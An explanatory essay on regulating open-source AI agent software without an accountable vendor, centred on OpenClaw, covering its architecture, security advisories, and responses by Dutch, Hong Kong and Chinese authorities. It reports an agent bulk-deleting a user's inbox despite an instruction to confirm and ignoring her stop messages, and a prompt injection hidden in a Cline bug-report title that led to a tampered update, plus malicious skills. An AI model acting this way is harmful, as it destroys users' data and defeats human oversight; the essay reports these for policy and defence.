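# What regulators can do about open-source AI agent software with no accountable vendor

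## Agent software that nobody sells

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. It can send an email, edit a file or run a command on somebody's computer. The model itself only produces text, so separate software, called an agent framework, connects it to tools and carries out the actions specified in its output. Companies sell some agent frameworks as products. Others are open source, which means anyone may download, run, change and share the code without paying or asking permission.

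That freedom is a problem for regulators because safety law mostly works through an accountable vendor, meaning a person or company that supplies a product and can be fined, sued or ordered to change it. When volunteers give code away, an authority that finds it unsafe may have nobody to contact. The best-known case is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that Peter Steinberger, a developer in Austria, published in November 2025. It soon became one of the most popular projects on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and a US nonprofit foundation has looked after it since July 2026.

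How much regulators can do about such software depends on which people and organizations it relies on to run. The easiest way to identify them is to trace a single request through the software.

### One request, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens inside OpenClaw and similar agents when, for example, a user asks the assistant to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

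The message arrives over a chat service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A small adapter for that service checks the sender against a list of people who may give orders and passes the message to the gateway. The gateway is a background process that connects the chat services, the tools and the rest of the framework. It runs either on the user's own machine or on a rented server, according to freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*.

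The framework then gathers standing instructions, the earlier conversation, stored facts such as where the user lives, and a description of each available tool, and sends them all to a language model. Often a company called a model provider runs the model and sells access through an API, the interface through which a program sends requests and receives answers. The model can also be open-weight, meaning anybody can download its parameters and run it without the developer's involvement.

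The model may answer in plain text or return a tool call, which is a structured request to fetch the forecast for a town. The framework reads the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the bundle and sends the bundle back. The model now has the forecast and can call a second tool to write a file. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the framework reaches its step limit. A reply then goes back through the gateway to the chat. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page in the official documentation, describes the same sequence and adds that the framework saves a record of the run.

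The tool call is the most important of these steps for safety because it happens on the side of the deployer, meaning whoever runs the agent and gives it access to accounts and data. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how the framework compares a command's text with a list of permitted commands, checks whether the user has approved it, and then executes it. Without a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for risky programs, the command has full access to the machine's files and running processes. According to the introductory page distributed with OpenClaw's code, tools in the main session run directly on the host machine unless the user sets up a sandbox. A remote model provider has no direct access to that machine and only receives and returns text.

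Users can extend the agent with skills, which are add-ons, usually written by third parties, that give it instructions or code for a task. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill describes how to reach a goal and the model decides at the time which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days. They call it a common misconception that a skill fixes the sequence of actions in advance. Security rules written into the agent's instruction files have a similar weakness, because the model reads them as text and later text can override them.

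In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Her messages telling it to stop had no effect, and according to Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

### Everyone the software depends on

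Yue could stop the agent because she was its deployer and could reach the machine. Other people and businesses help carry a request or helped get the software onto her computer. Maintainers control what goes into an open-source project and when it is released. Intermediaries are businesses that the software depends on but that did not make it. The table shows what each could stop, judging by how the system works.

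| Who | What they supply | What they could stop | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | The code and its updates | An unsafe feature, in new releases | Installed copies of older releases; other people's versions |
| Code host (GitHub) | The public home of the project | Downloads and joint work at that address | Installed copies; copies on other sites |
| Package registry (npm) | A packaged version that one command installs | The easiest route to installation and updates | Installation from the source code |
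| Skill registry (ClawHub) | Add-ons | The spread of a malicious skill | Skills already on users' machines or from elsewhere |
| Model provider | The model's answers | Requests from an account, or from a framework it can recognise | Use of another provider or a local model |
| Cloud host | Rented servers | Agents on its own servers | Agents on home and office computers |
| Messaging service | The chat channel | The agent's account on that service | Other channels; the agent's own browser page |
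| Deployer | The machine, the accounts and the permissions | Everything that agent does from then on | Other people's agents |

The last column lists a substitute for most of the intermediaries. OpenClaw works with hosted and local models, and Suwansathit and colleagues counted adapters for 15 messaging platforms. A measure against one intermediary therefore mainly makes the software less convenient for users who are willing to switch. Such a measure can still be very useful, because many people will not bother to switch.

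The deployer has the most control over any one agent, and the project's rules rely on this. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one operator, or one team whose members trust each other, per gateway. A deployer serving people who do not trust each other has to set up separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. A company with a security department can manage that, but it is a lot to expect of a hobbyist who installed the program on a laptop.

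Some people became deployers without knowing it. In January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used another AI to sort incoming reports. After exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update. Krebs on Security reported that thousands of systems ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full access to the machine, installed without the owners' consent.

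### Why product rules need an addressee

When a toaster catches fire, the regulator writes to the manufacturer, for practical reasons as much as moral ones. The manufacturer knows the design and can change it, can usually find out where the toasters went, has money to pay a fine, and has an address for court papers. Product regulation assumes that one party meets all of these conditions.

Free software can pull these things apart. The person who is able to change the code may have earned nothing from it and may have no idea who uses it. Businesses with money and lawyers may supply the servers or the model without any say over the design. OpenClaw's licence, the short and very permissive MIT licence, adds to the separation, because under it the authors give everyone the right to use and alter the code while disclaiming liability for what happens. (A disclaimer in a licence binds the people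 who accept the licence. It does not by itself settle what a regulator may demand, or what a stranger whom the software harms may claim.)

A lone developer is in one sense easy to find, because their name is on the project. An authority could in principle order them to fix a flaw. But it would have no sales to halt, and it could fine the developer no more than one person can pay. The developer may also respond by abandoning the project, which would leave every user without security updates.

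If a nonprofit foundation runs the project, the authority can deal with a legal person that has staff, a budget and an interest in its reputation. The foundation can answer questions and change the main version of the software, but its powers end there because an open-source licence lets others keep using and developing the software without it.

A fork is an independent copy of the project that someone else develops. If a known company owns the fork, the regulator can deal with it roughly as it would with any other vendor. If the owner is pseudonymous or has lost interest, the regulator has nobody to deal with, even though the code works as well as before.

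OpenClaw moved from a lone developer to a foundation in less than a year, and forks of it have existed almost from the start.

### From a weekend project to a foundation

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the code repository as created on 24 November 2025. Steinberger first called the program Clawdbot. It became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January.

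In those months the project lacked most of what one would look for in a vendor. In an earlier security policy, the maintainers called OpenClaw "a labor of love" and said they had no budget to pay people who reported flaws. They also named a security lead, Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a firm that tests clients' defences by breaking into them. A copy of the policy remains in an unrelated software package, Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5*.

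In February 2026, Steinberger wrote on his website, steipete.me, that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but that this did not excite him, having already spent 13 years building one. He was joining OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to work on agents, and OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source. OpenAI already sponsored the project.

The foundation followed in July. In the launch announcement, OpenClaw describes it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax status for charities, and names ten full-time employees: six engineers and four people for partnerships, finance, community and recruitment. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and other major donors include OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has contributed full-time maintainers. Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, supplies a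 core maintainer and became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones, although he works for OpenAI, where he leads a team developing shared improvements to the product. OpenAI has promised to keep the project independent. Even so, different organisations now hold legal responsibility for the software and practical control over it, and a regulator that wanted a design change might have to talk to both.

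The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, with code from 933 contributors. In *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, the post introducing the release, the foundation's community manager wrote, "We are not selling anything here" (Rudolph, 2026). New users supply their own model through an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a program on their own computer. The money people spend to use OpenClaw therefore goes to model providers.

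### How many users, how many flaws

Nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw, because copies of free software on private machines leave no central record. The usual stand-in is the number of GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that show interest but are weak evidence of use. Ecosyste.ms recorded 117,532 stars on 30 January 2026. By May, according to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw had more than 360,000 and was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. In *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, a post on GitHub's own blog, Cochran (2026) called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

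In its July announcement, the foundation reported 4.5 million new "claws" (the project's word for assistants) every week but did not explain how they were counted. At that rate the total would pass 200 million within a year. The figure probably includes repeated and short-lived installations, and it should not be read as a number of people.

The security figures are firmer. Suwansathit and colleagues collected all 470 security advisories, or formal notices of a flaw, that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by mid-February. Another 150 arrived in the second half of that month, while the maintainers were still working through the earlier ones, and 247 more followed by mid-April. The gateway accounted for 121, including seven critical and 47 high-severity flaws. Another 119 concerned the adapters for chat services,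 which repeatedly identified trusted senders by details that a sender can change, such as a display name. Pirch and colleagues reported in May that the CVE list, the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, had just over 100 entries for OpenClaw, five of them critical. The two counts are compatible, since many advisories never receive a CVE number.

A large number of advisories is ambiguous evidence because it partly reflects how many researchers were looking, and in early 2026 a great many were looking at OpenClaw. Abandoned software that no one examines has no advisories. More worryingly, the study by Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw was designed so that each component enforced its own rules about whom to trust, and no single policy covered the whole. An attacker could therefore combine three flaws, none rated critical, to get from a model's tool call to running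 code on the user's machine without a password. Repairing one component at a time does not remove that kind of weakness. Somebody has to be able to redesign the system, which is the sort of thing a regulator would normally demand of a manufacturer.

OpenClaw is not alone in this. Pirch and colleagues tested it alongside three similar agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The chip maker Nvidia built NemoClaw as a protective shell around OpenClaw. All four agents sent the model trusted instructions and untrusted material mixed together in the same text. They also found that well-known techniques from operating systems would reduce many of the weaknesses. A legal duty to apply these techniques would therefore be possible to meet.

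Other problems lay outside the core code. In March 2026 Krebs on Security reported that O'Reilly had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. A stranger could use such a page to read the agent's passwords and months of its owner's private messages. Deployers made these mistakes, though a more cautious design might have prevented some of them.

The other problem was the skill registry. Within 60 days of launch, attackers had uploaded more than 1,100 malicious skills to ClawHub, according to *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* (Tews and Kolpakov, 2026), a 2 March paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The skills came with convincing instructions that led users to paste in commands that sent their passwords and access keys to the attackers. Tews and Kolpakov object that ClawHub's response was voluntary and improvised. They want registries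 to have to report malicious packages, as drug makers report side effects, and to be liable if they fail to act. Their proposal would give the authority someone to hold responsible even if nobody was accountable for the framework itself, because somebody runs a registry day to day.

### A test for missing accountability

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), a study accepted for the October 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, also examines whether anyone can answer for OpenClaw. It starts from a standard definition of accountability as a relationship in which one side has to explain its conduct and the other can pass judgment, possibly with consequences. Most earlier research treated failures of this relationship as obstacles that better rules or more transparency would remove. *No One to Blame* argues that in some arrangements nobody is available to do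 the explaining, so no amount of effort helps until the arrangement itself changes.

To find out what such arrangements look like, they searched a database of academic publications, narrowed 472 results and some further references down to 15 papers, and sorted the relevant passages by theme. They then went through 27 interviews from an earlier, broader project of theirs with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, seven legal and seven from the study of technology in society. From this material they drew up a list of 20 conditions under which accountability fails, each with a diagnostic question. One question is whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for bad outcomes, and another is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene.

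A test of the questions on OpenClaw found 17 of the 20 conditions. The project had hundreds of contributors, no designated owner and no central kill switch. Its supply chain ran through five layers, from developers to individual operators, under a licence that disclaims liability. The test found no sign of people deferring too readily to the machine, actors arguing that the technology is too complex to govern, or pressure for profit.

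The score of 17 out of 20 calls for some caution. For this part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues relied on three public sources: the project's documentation, a volunteer's account of an agent that had published an attack on him, and one security analysis. They interviewed nobody at OpenClaw. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the score. Several of the conditions, such as being unable to go to court or feel remorse, would also apply to any product built on a language model, including those of large companies.

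Nguyen and colleagues consulted the documentation in March 2026, four months before the foundation's launch. Repeating the exercise today would probably change the answer about a designated owner, and perhaps one or two others. This fits their theory, which places the 20 conditions on a scale. Existing measures can resolve the conditions at one end, those in the middle require new rules or institutions, and nothing can resolve those at the other end because a machine lacks the necessary capacities. For that last group, they write, governance can only relocate or contain accountability, for instance by making human beings liable regardless of fault or by restricting where people may use such systems.

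### The foundation and the copies

The phrase "no accountable vendor" fits OpenClaw less well now than it did in the project's first months. The project now has an organisation with named employees and a finance officer, and the code's copyright notice bears the organisation's name. An authority that writes to the organisation can reasonably expect a reply, although its standing under EU product law is a separate question. Ordinary vendors have also started to build on the project. Microsoft has announced Scout, a business assistant that runs on OpenClaw's code, and customers can take complaints about Scout to Microsoft.

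None of this applies to copies of the code. The MIT licence lets people keep using, changing and redistributing it whatever the foundation later decides. Ecosyste.ms counted 16,578 forks on 30 January 2026, two months after the code was first published. GitHub counts every duplicate that a user makes on the site, and most are probably idle, but some are real projects. ClawMongo, for example, moves the agent's memory into a different database and is openly labelled a fork. Other copies are harder to identify. A reader could mistake one user's duplicate of the OpenClaw repository, which has no stars, for the foundation's own because it still carries the foundation's copyright notice. Copies of ZeroClaw, a similar agent, pose the same problem. Its developers, ZeroClaw Labs, posted a warning that only one repository is official and all others are unauthorised, but at least one copy in another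 account includes the same warning.

An order to the foundation would also do nothing about unmodified copies that people keep on their own machines and never update. Rudolph writes that before version 2.0 the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, most of them within a day or two of the last. The maintainers can publish a repair that quickly, but they cannot make every deployer install it. A copy that somebody set up in early February 2026 and then forgot would still contain many of the flaws that researchers reported over the following ten weeks.

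## Public warnings: the Netherlands, 2026

A regulator can warn the public about a program even when it cannot order anyone to fix it. On 12 February 2026, less than three months after Steinberger first published his code, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned the public against using OpenClaw and similar open-source agents.

In early February, the newspaper NRC called the fast-growing assistant a "disaster waiting to happen" in a headline. On 6 February, Zwinkels, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, sent the government nine questions about it.

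The AP was mainly worried about access. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the AP pointed out that users give the program full access to their computer, including email, files and online services. The AP named data breaches, account takeovers and remote access by outsiders as the main risks. According to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026), the AP also called OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" and urged users and companies not to run such tools on sensitive systems. The term is a little unfair to Steinberger and better fits the malicious skills on ClawHub, since a Trojan horse is normally a program whose author means harm.

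The AP was right about OpenClaw's security, and it warned early. Researchers filed most of the early advisories against the software in the two months after the warning.

### A warning addressed to nobody in particular

Under Article 58(2)(a) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an authority can formally warn a controller or processor that a planned use of personal data is likely to break the regulation. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it bears most of the duties under the GDPR. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The authority therefore has to assess a specific recipient's plan before issuing a warning. PPC Land described the AP's statement as a formal warning, but it was not one in this legal sense. If the AP learned that a Dutch hospital was about to connect OpenClaw to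 its patient records, it could send the hospital a warning under Article 58(2)(a). If the hospital went ahead anyway, the AP could use stronger powers in the same article, such as banning the processing and imposing a fine.

The statement of 12 February had no recipient of this kind. Its natural legal basis is Article 57, which includes among an authority's tasks making the public aware of risks in the processing of personal data and monitoring new technology that affects the protection of that data. Article 58(3)(b) also lets an authority issue opinions to the public on any data protection question.

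An authority can issue a public warning even when there is no vendor. It does not have to find out who controls the code or show that anybody has broken the law. This is useful with OpenClaw because a public warning can reach many developers and users to whom the authority could not send a formal one. A developer who publishes code and never sees the users' data does not normally decide how to process that data, and so is not its controller. A hobbyist whose agent sorts the family's email may fall outside the GDPR, since the regulation exempts purely personal and household activities.

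The drawback of a public warning is that nobody has to obey it. The GDPR gives people a right to challenge an authority's binding decisions about them in court, but its recitals (the explanatory notes that precede the articles) exclude opinions and advice from this right. Developers who object to a general warning about their project therefore have little to appeal against under the GDPR, and a user who ignores the warning breaks no rule by doing so.

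### The government's reply to parliament

State Secretary Aerdts of the economic affairs ministry answered the nine questions on 29 April, in a document published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Aerdts agreed that users could lose control of their assistants and that responsibility for the assistants' actions could become unclear. Citing the AP's advice, Aerdts said people should be very reluctant to use experimental agents such as OpenClaw for now and should keep them off systems with privacy-sensitive or confidential data.

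Zwinkels had also asked whether the government used such assistants itself. Aerdts replied that a government-wide position on generative AI, in force since April 2025, also covers agents. It requires public bodies to assess a system's impact before using it and to be clear about the public purpose. A 2025 survey of government bodies had found many more uses of generative AI than before but no sign of frequent use of autonomous assistants. This finding is only mildly reassuring, because OpenClaw first appeared in the last weeks of that year.

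In these answers Aerdts did not ban the software from government computers or propose a new power to deal with it. Most of the reply covered existing law, including the EU's AI Act, and frameworks the government was still drafting. Even so, the government had adopted the AP's statement as its own advice within eleven weeks, the clearest recorded effect of the warning.

### Hong Kong's list of safeguards

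In Hong Kong the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, or PCPD (2026), issued an alert on 16 March. It named much the same risks as the AP, and added that an agent might misread a command and delete all of a user's email, which is close to what had happened to Summer Yue a few weeks earlier. Its advice was milder. The PCPD did not ask people to avoid OpenClaw and instead told them how to use it more safely:

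- give the agent only the access that a task requires, and no administrator rights
- download the latest version from official channels, and avoid third-party versions
- run the agent in an environment separate from the main computer or server, and limit its exposure to the internet
- check skills for malicious code, and leave them alone if their safety is uncertain
- keep reassessing the risks, and have a person make the final decision where the consequences for someone could be serious.

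This is more useful than a plain "be careful", but some of it is hard to follow, especially the advice to check a skill. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied the three automatic scanners whose results appear on ClawHub. The scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had examined. Two experienced reviewers then judged 180 skills by hand without seeing the scanners' results. The weakest scanner flagged about 22% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the strongest about 61%. (These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files could be matched exactly, so they may not hold for the whole registry.) Feedback from other users was also scarce, since 78% of the skills listed in June had neither a star nor a comment. A person without programming experience who took the PCPD's advice literally would install very few skills.

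The Hong Kong government was stricter with its own staff. It told departments not to install OpenClaw, according to *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026), an AFP report published in The Star. An employer can give that order regardless of who wrote the software. Authorities in mainland China issued their own security guidelines and restrictions the same month.

The PCPD later followed the alert with longer guidance on agentic AI, including a security checklist that starts with why an organisation will collect personal data. The law firm Reed Smith describes the guidance as the regulator's first publication devoted to agentic AI and notes that it came after rapid adoption of OpenClaw and similar tools in Hong Kong. The PCPD also checked how 60 organisations' use of AI affected privacy and found no contravention, according to Digital Watch's *Hong Kong checks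 AI privacy compliance across sectors*. Those checks began in January, before the alert, so they cannot show whether anybody followed it.

### Use kept growing

The obvious objection is that people kept installing OpenClaw after the Dutch warning. Xiong and Zhang found 33,399 skills on ClawHub in March and 65,175 in June. Skill authors had created 63% of the June total in March and April, the two months after the warning. Recorded changes to the main code also rose, from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026.

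Growth later slowed. The number of new skills peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that level by May, and changes to the code dropped to 7,124 in June. This slowdown is not good evidence that the warnings worked, because the figures are global and measure authors' activity more than users', and a decline is to be expected after any sudden craze.

Counts of exposed installations are no better as a test. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 OpenClaw instances that anyone could reach from the internet, according to TechRadar's *'The math is simple'*, while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000. Nothing shows that the two counts used the same method, so the difference can't be read as a twelvefold increase. Neither is a before-and-after count for the Netherlands. Such a count should be feasible, because internet scans record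 addresses that researchers can usually assign to a country. Researchers could compare Dutch installations with Belgian ones in the weeks around 12 February, though the scans would miss every copy behind a home router.

Installation counts are also a poor measure of whether people followed the warnings. The AP asked people to keep agents off sensitive systems, and the PCPD asked them to separate agents from their main computers. Someone who moves OpenClaw to a spare laptop with no private files has done what both authorities wanted, but still counts as one installation. A better measure would be how many agents can reach sensitive data, which the available figures do not show.

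### Two warnings in Germany

Older cases give a better idea of what a warning can do. In January 2010 a German government agency warned against using Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. Mozilla's *People in Germany Are Switching Browsers* (2010) reports that, from the Friday of the warning to the following Monday, Internet Explorer users in Germany downloaded just over 300,000 more copies of Mozilla's own browser, Firefox, than Mozilla would normally have expected.

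That is a large response in four days, although Mozilla had an interest in reporting it and a download does not prove that anyone switched browsers for good. A reader commented below the post that the German agency had issued equally strong warnings about Internet Explorer before, with much less effect. If so, the result depended on more than the warning. It also helped that the advice was easy to follow, since Firefox was free and did the same job. OpenClaw's users have no such easy alternative. Pirch and colleagues found that three similar agents also mixed trusted and untrusted text, so switching to one of them would not remove this basic weakness.

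In the second case, the product had a vendor. On 15 March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised people to replace antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI had no proof of a concrete threat from the products, but antivirus software has deep access to a computer, which an attacker could misuse. The BSI acted under a specific statutory power to warn about products.

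Kaspersky went to court within a week. An administrative court in Cologne rejected its urgent application on 1 April, and a higher court in Münster dismissed the appeal on 28 April, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. In June Germany's constitutional court, the BVerfG (2022), declined to hear the company's complaint because the company had not yet gone through full proceedings in the ordinary courts. Four years later the warning still stood. heise online's *Kaspersky* reports that the company was lobbying members of parliament to have it withdrawn and claimed to have lost hundreds of millions because of it. The company has reason to exaggerate its losses, and it was also facing sanctions in the United States and elsewhere, but its efforts suggest that the warning harmed its business.

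OpenClaw is free, so it loses no revenue when a Dutch company decides against it, and a warning gives its maintainers less reason to change the design than a commercial vendor would have. They may still care about their reputation, and the foundation's donors probably do. One small advantage for the authority is that it is unlikely to spend months defending the warning against a company trying to recover lost sales.

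### What a careful organisation should have known

People who receive a security message directly may not act on it, and a press statement is even easier to miss. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) describes a campaign to notify website owners that their sites used Google Analytics, a tool for measuring visits, without a setting that protects visitors' privacy. Of the owners who later answered a survey question about the fault, only 13% had known of it beforehand. The researchers also asked owners who still had not fixed it why, allowing them to give several reasons. Among 54 replies, 22 said that they had been unaware of the problem, 20 that they did not know how to solve it, and only six that the message had not seemed serious. Owners who answer surveys are probably more conscientious than average, but the replies suggest that ignorance is a bigger obstacle than defiance.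 They also support the PCPD's approach of telling people exactly what to do.

Organisations also have reason to pay attention to the AP's statement because someone may later ask what they knew. Dutch courts judge carelessness partly by a test from a 1965 Supreme Court case, in which a café customer fell through an open cellar hatch. They consider how likely it was that people would not watch out, how likely an accident was, how serious it could be, and how much trouble precautions would have been. If a company connected OpenClaw to its customer database in March 2026 and an attacker stole the data, the company could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the danger, because the AP had already warned of it. The recommended precaution, keeping the agent away from the database, would have been little trouble. The GDPR's security duties support the same conclusion because they also depend on the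 risk.

The AP's warning is still advice, not a binding rule. Taylor Wessing noted that the law did not regulate how organisations should handle the Kaspersky warning. A company would have a decent defence if it had read the AP's warning, tested OpenClaw on an isolated machine and written down its reasons, but it would probably lose if it had never considered the matter.

Companies seldom publish their internal software rules, so it is difficult to tell how many changed them. The warnings did reach people who advise on such rules. The law firm Mishcon de Reya published *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* (2026) eleven days after the AP's statement, though the timing may be a coincidence. In April, Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026) covered the PCPD's alert alongside responses from regulators elsewhere. Notes like these give compliance departments a reason to ask whether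 employees are running OpenClaw.

The threat of a later dispute matters much less to a hobbyist who runs an agent at home, since the hobbyist is usually the first person harmed by a mistake. No warning could have helped the people who received OpenClaw through the tampered Cline update, because they did not know they had it.

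## Bans on state and bank computers: China, 2026

A public warning leaves the decision to the user, but an employer can forbid a program on its own machines. The Chinese state is a very large employer and owns the country's largest banks, and in March 2026 it reportedly used this power to restrict OpenClaw. The program was then at the height of a craze in China, which users called "raising lobsters" after its red mascot.

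### The notices

Most public knowledge of the ban comes from one Bloomberg story, published by Bloomberg Law (2026) on 11 March and reprinted in full by The Star as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that government agencies and state-owned companies had received notices in the previous few days warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several recipients also had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal.

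According to Bloomberg, the instructions varied in strictness. For some employees the rule also covered personal phones on the company's network, and a single source said it extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval. The industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies, which could have confirmed the account, did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's questions.

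Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* relied on the Bloomberg report, but its headline is firmer than that report supports. *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also mentions bans at state-owned enterprises and in several schools, but it may partly draw on the same press reports.

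### What the authorities published

The documents that Chinese authorities published that month contain a lot of advice but no general ban. On 10 March, the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, issued an alert about OpenClaw's default security settings, which it called "extremely fragile", according to China Daily (2026). CNCERT warned of dangers including stolen credentials, accidental deletion of data and malicious plugins, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026).

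The industry ministry's vulnerability database followed on 11 March, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), with "six dos and six don'ts". Its staff had worked on them with security companies and agent providers. The table condenses the full Chinese text, reproduced in People's Daily's *Industry Ministry: "Six Dos and Six Don'ts" for Using "Lobster"* (2026).

| Subject | Do | Don't |
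|---|---|---|
| Versions | Get the latest stable release from official channels and turn on update reminders | Use third-party mirrors or old releases |
| Internet exposure | Check for it regularly; if outside access is essential, encrypt it and limit who can connect | Leave an agent open to the internet |
| Permissions | Grant the minimum, and confirm important actions such as deleting files or sending data | Install from an administrator account |
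| Skills | Read the code before installing | Use skills that ask for a password, a ZIP download or a shell script |
| Manipulation | Filter suspicious web pages; if the agent behaves oddly, disconnect it and reset passwords | Visit unknown sites, click on strange links or read untrusted documents |
| Upkeep | Patch flaws and follow official security notices | Turn off detailed logs |

Most of this is sensible, and it resembles the advice Hong Kong's privacy commissioner gave a few days later. But the advice on untrusted documents is nearly impossible to follow for anyone who uses the agent to sort email, since strangers write much of it.

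The text's passage on offices comes closest to a ban. It forbids unapproved agents on internal networks and tells organisations to keep approved ones on a separate part of the network. But the text also lists party and government bodies among the users who can run security software alongside the agent, so some public offices were evidently expected to keep using OpenClaw. That is more consistent with the milder notices Bloomberg described, which required approval, than with a complete prohibition.

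A state research centre for industrial information security issued a stricter warning about OpenClaw in factories. It told companies that, in principle, they should not give the agent system-level permissions, and that they should never connect it directly to an industrial control network. It worried that an agent might ignore an operator's legitimate command, issue a wrong one, and stop a production line or damage equipment. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that on 22 March CNCERT and an industry association added recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

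At its annual technology conference on 11 March, China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, called for managing AI in finance in a "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" manner, according to Tom's Hardware. The National Internet Finance Association, an industry body backed by the central bank, was more specific. Du (2026), in *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector*, reports that some people were already using OpenClaw to watch share prices and test investment strategies. The association warned that an automated mistake could transfer money or buy a product nobody wanted, and that liability would be hard to determine. It was also concerned that the agent's memory might keep credit records or loan documents for longer than the bank's original purpose required.

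Du describes this alert as a call for caution, while Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026) describes it as a warning against using the tool. The difference matters for a bank's compliance, but a large state bank that had also received one of the private notices would probably have followed the stricter instruction.

### Why the state needed no vendor

Three different powers could support these measures, and none depends on the software's author. A government office is an employer and owns its computers, so it can decide what runs on them without proving that a program is illegal or even especially dangerous. China's internet regulator had already used this kind of authority for AI in general. Its guide to government use of AI models, which CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application* translates, urges lower levels of government to use the same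 systems as the levels above them. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

The government can also give instructions to state-owned companies as their owner. It has neither of these powers over private banks, but it can act as their supervisor. A bank needs a licence and has to satisfy the supervisor that it controls its risks, including those from free software. In June 2026 China's financial regulator told banks and insurers to include AI in their overall risk management and to review its use regularly. It also wanted them to prevent opaque models from making it difficult to hold anyone responsible for key business processes, according to Yicai's *Financial Regulator Forbids Misuse of AI to Fabricate Information and Manipulate Prices* (2026). Yicai's summary of the guidance does not mention agents, but the duties are broad enough to cover them, so a bank that lost customer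 data through OpenClaw could not use the lack of a vendor as an excuse.

The order to report existing installations may have been the most useful part of the March notices. An employer can ask its staff and search its own machines, then remove old copies that the software's maintainers cannot reach. Bloomberg's sources did not say how many installations the checks found, so it is unknown how well this worked.

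A ban on installing software doesn't stop employees from using an agent in the cloud. China Daily's report on the CNCERT alert noted that the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered OpenClaw with one click, so an employee could rent an agent there and send it work documents. Xindengtong's *Trust Industry Urgently "Blocks" AI Agents* (2026) reported on 9 October that several trust companies, which manage assets for clients, had forbidden staff to upload internal files to AI agents after regulators in several places issued alerts about OpenClaw. This rule applies wherever the agent runs, but it is harder to enforce, because a company can more easily search its laptops for a program than check what an employee pasted into a chat window at home.

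### Subsidies for the same software

Local governments were offering money while central bodies were issuing warnings. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was consulting on a draft policy that would pay up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications, according to Tom's Hardware. The Star reported multimillion-yuan subsidies for startups in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi. CFR attributes the offers to competition among local governments to show support for priority technologies.

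Companies were keen too. Tencent, Alibaba and the AI developers Moonshot and MiniMax had released their own versions of OpenClaw that were easy to install. MiniMax's shares had risen nearly 640% in the two months since its stock market listing, partly because of OpenClaw. A photograph in Caixin shows people queuing to have OpenClaw installed outside the Beijing headquarters of Baidu, another large technology company, on the day of the Bloomberg story.

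The two policies can be consistent, since a government can reasonably keep an insecure program away from tax records and still want its companies to build better versions. The commercial versions are also easier to regulate, because each has an accountable vendor with an office in China. An authority can order Tencent to change a default setting in its product, but it has no vendor to order when a student downloads the open-source program from GitHub.

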